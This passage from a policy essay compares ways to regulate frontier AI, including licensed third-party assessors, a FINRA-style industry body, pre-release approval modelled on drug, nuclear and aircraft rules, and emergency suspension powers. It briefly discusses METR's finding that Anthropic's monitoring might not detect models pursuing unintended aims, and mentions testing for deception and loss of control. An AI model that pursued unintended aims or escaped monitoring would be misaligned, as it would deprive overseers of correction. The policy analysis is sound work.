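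The department would have to revoke a licence if the organisation misled it, lost its independence, ignored its own plan or fell behind the technology. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception gives organisations a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable deficiency, until officials can no longer tell which warnings are serious.

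The standard is hard to apply. Under the bill, risk controls are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic, and each organisation would propose its own way of doing so. Two honest assessors could easily disagree, and a developer could choose the one who tended to be more lenient.

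After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or planned to do, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not generally require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although Commerce could write rules on when the developer must do so. The assessor could not block a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

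### Credit ratings before 2008

Financial markets had relied on private assessors like these for decades. Before the financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities. A bank putting together a mortgage-backed security could show the deal to several agencies, hear their preliminary views and hire the most generous. Many pension funds and banks could buy only highly rated securities, so a top rating was worth a lot of money to the seller.

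Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the financial crisis. Its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Reputation was a weaker check on the rating agencies than their defenders used to argue. Nobody pays for a rating that investors don't trust, but the penalty for a bad rating was years away and shared with competitors, while a bank could take its next deal elsewhere that week. Conflicts of interest contributed to the bad ratings, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, a mistake that an agency with no conflict might have made too.

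Frontier AI has both problems. Only a few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, so a verification organisation that lost one client could lose a large share of its income. Assessment methods are also new. The bill would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without that protection, few small organisations would take on the work, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the protection removes one of the usual reasons for an assessor to be careful.

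In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still generally choose their own raters.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such a change works comes from factories in India. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, required many polluting plants to get a yearly audit from a private firm that the plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

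The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then revisited some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

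Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy their customers. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

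This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two countries or two decades, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. But random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks were all introduced together, so we can't tell which of them produced the effect. A legislator who copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller benefit.

The reform would carry over to AI with some changes. With perhaps three qualified assessors and five developers, random assignment would still take the choice away from the developer, though each assessor would soon get to know every company in the industry. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which is effectively a back-check, but the developer still chooses the initial assessor. Thomas objects to licensed auditors partly because the government would have to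 duplicate their tests to know whether the results were valid, but in Gujarat it was enough to repeat a sample.

But a chimney has a true emission level that a second engineer can measure. A second laboratory could repeat a test of whether a model gives useful answers about making a virus. It could not use a repeat test to check a judgement that a company's precautions are adequate overall.

### METR's review of Anthropic

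In October 2026 METR, the nonprofit evaluator whose request for material led Anthropic's staff to the fourth break-in, published an example of such a judgement, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

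METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The headline that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low leaves out most of this. If METR is right, that finding becomes less reassuring as models improve, and the company's methods might give no warning when this happens. METR also had access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so an academic working from the public version would have judged it too favourably.

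An outside reviewer with access can test whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion and correct the public record where the company has left something out. METR could not establish that the models were safe, and probably nobody could have with the methods available. Some critics question METR's independence from the companies it reviews, but in this case at least, it published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

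An assessor under the FRONTIER Act could treat the same findings, "Probably low, but we might not know if it weren't," as a pass or as a material weakness, depending on the regulations.

### Hassabis's proposal

Another option is to let the industry run the testing body under government supervision. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, independent experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year.

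At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The rules would also cover foreign and open-weight models. If dangers grew, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

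The power to delay products needs legal backing, because rival companies that agree among themselves to delay their products may break antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on private AI governance.

Many executives liked the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it and notes favorable comments from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

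### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. The term "self-regulatory" misleads people, because a brokerage firm that wants to deal in securities with the public generally has to join. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to its chief executive, Cook, in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*. Thomas puts its budget, which the industry funds, at $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's.

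FINRA's staff examine firms, investigate complaints and can fine a broker or bar one for life. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, but minor changes can take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. This is much faster than a federal agency can normally change its own rules. That speed is a large part of the appeal of a similar regulator for AI, where a test can become useless within months.

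Thomas took up the idea again in July. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in much that Hassabis left open.

| | FINRA | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokerage firms, compulsory | Frontier developers, voluntary at first | American developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, compulsory |
| Funding | Fees from the industry | The AI industry | A levy on providers of computing power |
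| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors, plus the chief executive | Independent majority | Independent governors ahead by two or three seats |
| Supervisor | SEC | US government | A new Commerce Department body built from CAISI |

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates advanced models. Thomas would have the supervisor adjust the membership threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Staff would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even if the company meant to use them only internally. If the members were slow to write a rule, the supervisor could set a deadline and then write the rule itself.

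Thomas's funding plan improves on FINRA's. A levy on computing power would reach developers through their suppliers, so no single company could threaten to withhold its contribution. It would also let the body pay engineers what they would earn in industry, which he puts at roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress usually lets civil servants earn.

Thomas's other main argument is that a private body would be less open to political abuse. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal regulator of AI would answer to the White House. Only the private body's own board could dismiss its members. This would offer some protection against officials overreaching by holding back a model for political reasons, although the supervisor who approves the body's rules and budget would still be a political appointee.

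### Who picks the public's representatives

Supporters of the plan rely heavily on the independent majority to prevent capture. FINRA got its own public majority after a scandal involving its predecessor, which ran the Nasdaq stock market. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that the predecessor had failed to enforce its rules and that dealers had undue influence over it. The settlement required stronger public representation.

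On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it return to an industry majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, and that public governors would hold 41.7% to 47.4% of the seats the two groups share. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when it gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff, independent hearings and SEC oversight would protect its neutrality. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

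Those arguments about Nasdaq are reasonable, but they do less to answer the worry that a regulator might go easy on the firms that fund it. That worry applies whether or not the regulator owns a stock exchange. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) explains that the board appoints the public governors from names proposed by a nominating committee. The new rules would allow an industry majority on that committee as well as on the board, so the industry could end up choosing the people who are supposed to represent the public.

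Thomas's design has a milder form of the same problem. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. He wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but the rule also lets the industry reject anyone it expects to be strict. Dropping the requirement for industry support would do little harm, since the industry already has its own seats.

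A board's independent majority can also weaken without any change in the rules. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a concern about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors' conflicts of interest shift over time and draw the board's attention away from the public.

### FINRA's critics and the replies

Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over small investors, and that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label risky brokerages "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

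Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, made a similar complaint years earlier. It said FINRA's plans for brokers with long disciplinary histories were too weak (InvestmentNews, *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers*, 2018). On AI, Better Markets (2026) has urged Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee to give the public interest "a seat at the table" before the rules become fixed.

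Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (2026), written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, would let a self-regulatory body handle part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly wants some assurance that AI companies will make decisions with the public interest in mind.

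Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture, and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas a formal body would at least move the argument into public proceedings. He also thinks an AI version would be easier to watch than FINRA because it would have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has thousands. He acknowledges that a small membership would also give each company more influence over the body. A brokerage with fifty staff has little sway over FINRA, but each member of a twelve-company body would be rich, famous and essential to its work.

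The reply would be more convincing if the alternative to self-regulation were no regulation. Steele and Wheeler are asking for a public regulator with power of its own, and Thomas's design includes one. His supervisor could write rules, bring cases and punish the industry body for neglecting its duties. Steele and Wheeler would probably disagree with Thomas about whether the supervisor would use those powers. The SEC oversaw FINRA's predecessor throughout the period when dealers were keeping the gap between their buying and selling prices wide.

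Defenders of an industry-run regulator emphasise its speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that AI capabilities can change faster than federal agencies can write rules, and that an industry-funded body could update its tests while the government kept the final say. The Cato Institute (2026) sees a conflict between quick updates and the government's final say. If a law required certification before release, the body could keep a company's main product off the market, and courts are reluctant to leave such decisions to a private organisation. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, as the Cato Institute recounts, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case.

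By the same logic, a government agency might have to review an industry body's decision to keep a frontier model off the market before that decision took effect. The industry body might then be no faster than a public one at making the few decisions that matter most. Its speed would still help with routine work, such as replacing an outdated test.

People from both parties have criticized FINRA for opposite reasons. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, called it both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Both complaints can be true of a regulator that is harsh with small firms and lenient with large ones.

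### Voluntary reviews

Washington has so far adopted only the voluntary part, in the September agreement between President Trump and industry leaders. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could invite a respected assessor, as Anthropic did with METR, or ask a friendlier one a narrower question, and either would satisfy the agreement.

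Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, raised this problem with Hassabis's plan in July. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but said there had to be a clear and precise roadmap to mandatory ones, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without a date in law, the move to mandatory tests depends on someone deciding that the tests are good enough, and a company that expects to fail them can always argue that they need more work.

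## Approval before release, and what it did in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

When a developer needs approval before release, a late review holds up the product, whereas a late audit is only a nuisance. This can happen even if the regulator has found no fault or has not started the review. While it waits, the developer pays for staff and computers that it cannot earn anything from, and a competitor abroad may already be selling something similar.

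The default when an agency does not respond matters about as much as the safety standard. A law could let a model go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objects, or keep it off the market until the agency approves it. Even if the agency ran the same tests under both laws, a backlog would block releases only under the second. Most AI proposals that people call approval, or compare to drug and aircraft licensing, would let a model go ahead if the government did nothing.

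### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

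The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It is also narrow, and would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while creating the benchmark that a mandatory scheme would need. That is true for cyberattacks, but a mandatory scheme would still need new tests for other risks.

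It soon became harder to call the arrangement voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and by July 8 officials had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and describes the incentives behind them. Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, but the description seems right. A company that has just seen a rival lose two products will probably agree to a government request. The administration reportedly finished its framework for such reviews in early August and declined to publish it, so outsiders could not tell what standards a model had to meet.

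### Amodei's FAA for AI

Eight days after the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

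Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure laws. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so binding rules could easily have required pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says this model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

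The detailed version of the proposal resembles the FAA less than the essay suggests. Anthropic (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse, and would regularly hire an independent evaluator to review its conclusions. The agency could then act in four situations:

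- the company had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases the agency could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests options for guarding against overreach. Lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy and forbid it from acting on its own opinion of a model's risk.

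An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer whose reports were in order could release a model without hearing from the agency. If lawmakers adopted all of the plan's options, an agency whose own scientists thought a model was dangerous could do nothing unless the company or its evaluator had reached the same conclusion. That would protect developers well against a vindictive official, but it would make safety depend heavily on the evaluator, whom the company would normally choose.

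### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give government a larger role in testing models but a smaller one in deciding whether to release them. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

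Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique that borrows OpenAI's title, says that an evaluator who cannot refuse permission does not really control release. She accepts that disclosure and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but they are weakest for catastrophes, since a court judgment after an epidemic would not undo it. The deadline makes this worse. Permission is automatic if CAISI misses it, so developers would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a short extension instead.

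Her extension seems better than either extreme, provided it happens only once, because an agency that can extend its own deadline indefinitely has a veto in practice. She also credits OpenAI's design with preventing any single official from blocking a release, a point its critics tend to skip.

### Stopping a model after release

Lawmakers can also let a developer release its model and give officials the power to stop the model later. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported one such bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the fullest version of this approach. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also wanted the Act to include rules on containing models during tests.

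Under section 8, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would usually go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.
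2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on it within 30 days. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. After that, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it by making a new finding on the current facts.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could review a final order but not a provisional one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken or malicious order could keep a model off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence, a long time in an industry where a lead may last a few months. But the Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

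Under one clause, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only "if the Secretary has published methods" for doing so. This gives an official who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any. Another clause makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not stop an official who gave a different reason.

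The European Union has had a comparable power since August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate", and can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding.

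| Scheme | If the government does nothing | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Release goes ahead | None in the order |
| Anthropic's framework | Release goes ahead if the reports are in order | Yes, possibly only through a court |
| OpenAI's framework | Release goes ahead after the deadline | None |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Release goes ahead | Temporary emergency orders |
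| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model stays on the market | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US drug approval since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Refusal or withdrawal |
| US aircraft certification | The aircraft carries no passengers | Refusal or grounding |

Evidence about drugs and aircraft is therefore most relevant to stricter schemes than these, such as the compulsory certification that Hassabis would eventually allow. But lighter schemes can become stricter, and Amodei expects that AI may one day need rules closer to those for nuclear material.

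### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

American drug law once treated a regulator's silence as permission, much as OpenAI's plan would. Under a 1938 statute, a company filed evidence that its drug was safe and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were thin and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day period. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States, where most of the exposure came from samples that the company had given doctors in a loosely supervised trial.

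In 1962 Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using controlled trials. They could not sell it until the FDA approved it, and the agency gained much more control over human trials.

Thalidomide was a safety disaster, but the old safety rule and a stubborn reviewer had largely kept it out of the United States. Tighter control of trials addressed the harm it did there. An effectiveness test would not have stopped the drug, because it worked as a sedative. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether that test was worth having.

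### Peltzman's missing drugs

Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist, gave the most famous answer in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. To estimate what would have happened without the new law, Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, based mainly on market size. It predicted about 40 a year for the following decade too, so he attributed essentially the whole drop to the amendments.

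He then tried to measure what patients had gained. He reasoned that if the old law had let through many useless drugs, doctors would have tried them and given them up, so sales of drugs introduced before 1962 should have fallen faster than sales of those introduced later. He found little sign of this. He estimated that, after counting its benefits, the 1962 law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions would have.

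Studies of the "drug lag" seemed to agree. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain for the decade after 1962 and found that nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Some of those drugs were valuable, but others showed the benefits of waiting. British doctors prescribed the heart drug practolol, which the FDA had never approved, for several years before its maker withdrew it from general use because it damaged patients' eyes.

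Critics attacked Peltzman's method. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. His model had about fifteen yearly observations and no way to represent a general slowdown in discovery, so its estimate of the law's effect included everything else that changed at about the same time. He also counted drugs without weighing their importance, and FDA officials argued that the number of important ones had hardly changed.

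Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas dealt with the general slowdown in 1978 by using Britain as a comparison. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened anyway, the amendments roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, though far smaller than Peltzman's approach would imply. (Britain had also tightened its checks after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate what regulation did.)

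Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weaker than his estimate of the costs, because it relied on doctors noticing when a drug didn't work, which is hard when most patients get better anyway. The 1962 law also required a review of drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, so patients had been buying many drugs that didn't work without the market correcting it.

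Much of the lag arose because the FDA had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more staff in return for meeting target dates. Review times fell sharply, and by the 2000s the agency was usually faster than its European counterpart, with the effectiveness test still in place. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

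Review targets also have drawbacks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed some of their data. The FDA's deadline is milder than the one OpenAI proposes, because a drug whose review runs late still stays off the market. The fees are probably the more useful precedent for CAISI. Khan estimates that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and expects paying scarce experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

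### What made American reactors expensive

Nuclear power is the usual example of regulation killing a technology. An American company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and regulators could demand changes in between. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that, among plants completed between 1971 and 1978, the cost of nuclear capacity rose by 142% after inflation, compared with 68% for coal. It attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety requirements. New rules during construction were expensive because they could force a builder to tear out pipes and supports it had just installed, while interest accumulated on a plant that earned nothing.

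In Komanoff's account, operators and regulators discovered more ways for reactors to fail as more of them came into service, and regulators tightened the standards partly to stop total risk from growing with the number of plants. Some of the apparent cost of regulation came from finding out that the early designs were inadequate.

Later work attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, breaks down American costs item by item. "Soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry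 had expected. These categories overlap with regulation to some extent, since inspections create work for supervisors, but it is hard to blame the regulator when a builder starts pouring concrete before finishing the design.

Other countries provide the best evidence that approval alone did not cause the American result. In a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that construction costs rose far more in the United States than in most of the other countries, and fell by about half in South Korea between the early 1970s and 2008. French and Korean builders also needed a regulator's permission. But each country had one dominant utility that built the same few designs repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities ordered custom plants from many contractors. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel found in 2015 that costs in France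 and the United States fell when the same firm built the same design again.

The Korean figures come largely from the industry, and other researchers have questioned them. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers to Korean reactors had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipped checks.

American regulation seems to have added a lot to the cost of reactors, mostly because regulators changed their requirements during construction. Fragmented buyers and poor project management seem to have added at least as much. For AI, this is a better argument for settling the tests before training begins than for having no tests.

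### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A company with a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA first agree on which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does the calculations and runs ground and flight tests, and the FAA issues the certificate when it is satisfied. The process commonly takes five to nine years. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

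Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Certification doesn't explain all of the improvement. Jet engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and independent investigators studied every crash and published what they found. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these changes. Still, aviation shows that strict approval can coexist with a huge industry and low fares, although fares are low partly because the federal government stopped controlling which airlines could enter the market and which routes they could fly.

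The FAA has never done all this checking itself. The law lets it delegate work to private specialists, including the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions these tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The version it first described to the FAA was weak. Later in development, Boeing's engineers made it about four times as powerful and let it act on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could put the aircraft into a dive. Key FAA officials, who did not know about the change, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and to let pilots of older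 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training proved necessary.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, after delegating most of the detailed work to Boeing. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In 2020 the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

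The FAA had full legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know enough to see that it should, because the people who understood MCAS worked for Boeing. An AI regulator would start in a similar position. The problem may be easier to fix in AI, however, because the FAA oversees thousands of companies and designs, while Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. She argues that at this scale government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be faster than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

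Boeing also certified the MAX as a modification of the original 737, amending a type certificate from 1967, and so avoided meeting some newer standards. AI developers update their models constantly, and someone has to decide which updates need a new review. OpenAI's plan calls for clear thresholds. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary, and leaves the Commerce Department to write the criteria for which changes qualify. Loose criteria would let a developer make many small changes without a new review, until the model was very different from the one officials had examined.

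### Who gets the blame

A regulator can make two opposite mistakes. If it approves a dangerous drug, reporters can find the victims and Congress can hold hearings. If it delays a good one, some patients die of a disease they already had, and their families usually never learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. An official who wants to keep his job has good reason to fear the first mistake more, even if the second kills more people.

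Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on the agency's approvals but none on its failure to approve a drug. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin, says his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor refused to sign because such a quick decision would look terrible if anything went wrong. Miller waited until the supervisor was on holiday and got the signature from someone more senior.

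This pressure weakens when the victims of delay can organise. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency soon created faster approval routes for treatments of deadly diseases. Its caution still seems poorly matched to the severity of the disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) found the agency's standard of proof too strict for the deadliest illnesses with few treatments, and too lenient for some milder ones.

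Regulators are most easily blamed for disturbing the existing state of affairs, which makes them slow to approve a product before release and slow to stop it afterwards. This explains the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX, which otherwise seems to contradict the theory. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA left the aircraft flying until after the second crash, and grounded it later than most of the world did. Because the MAX was already in service, grounding it would have stranded passengers and cost airlines money immediately, while the harm from waiting was only a probability.

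If this is right, the choice of default affects which mistakes an AI regulator will make. Under mandatory approval, the regulator would tend to hold models back too long. With the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the EU's law, it would tend to act too late, when millions of people and businesses already depended on the model.

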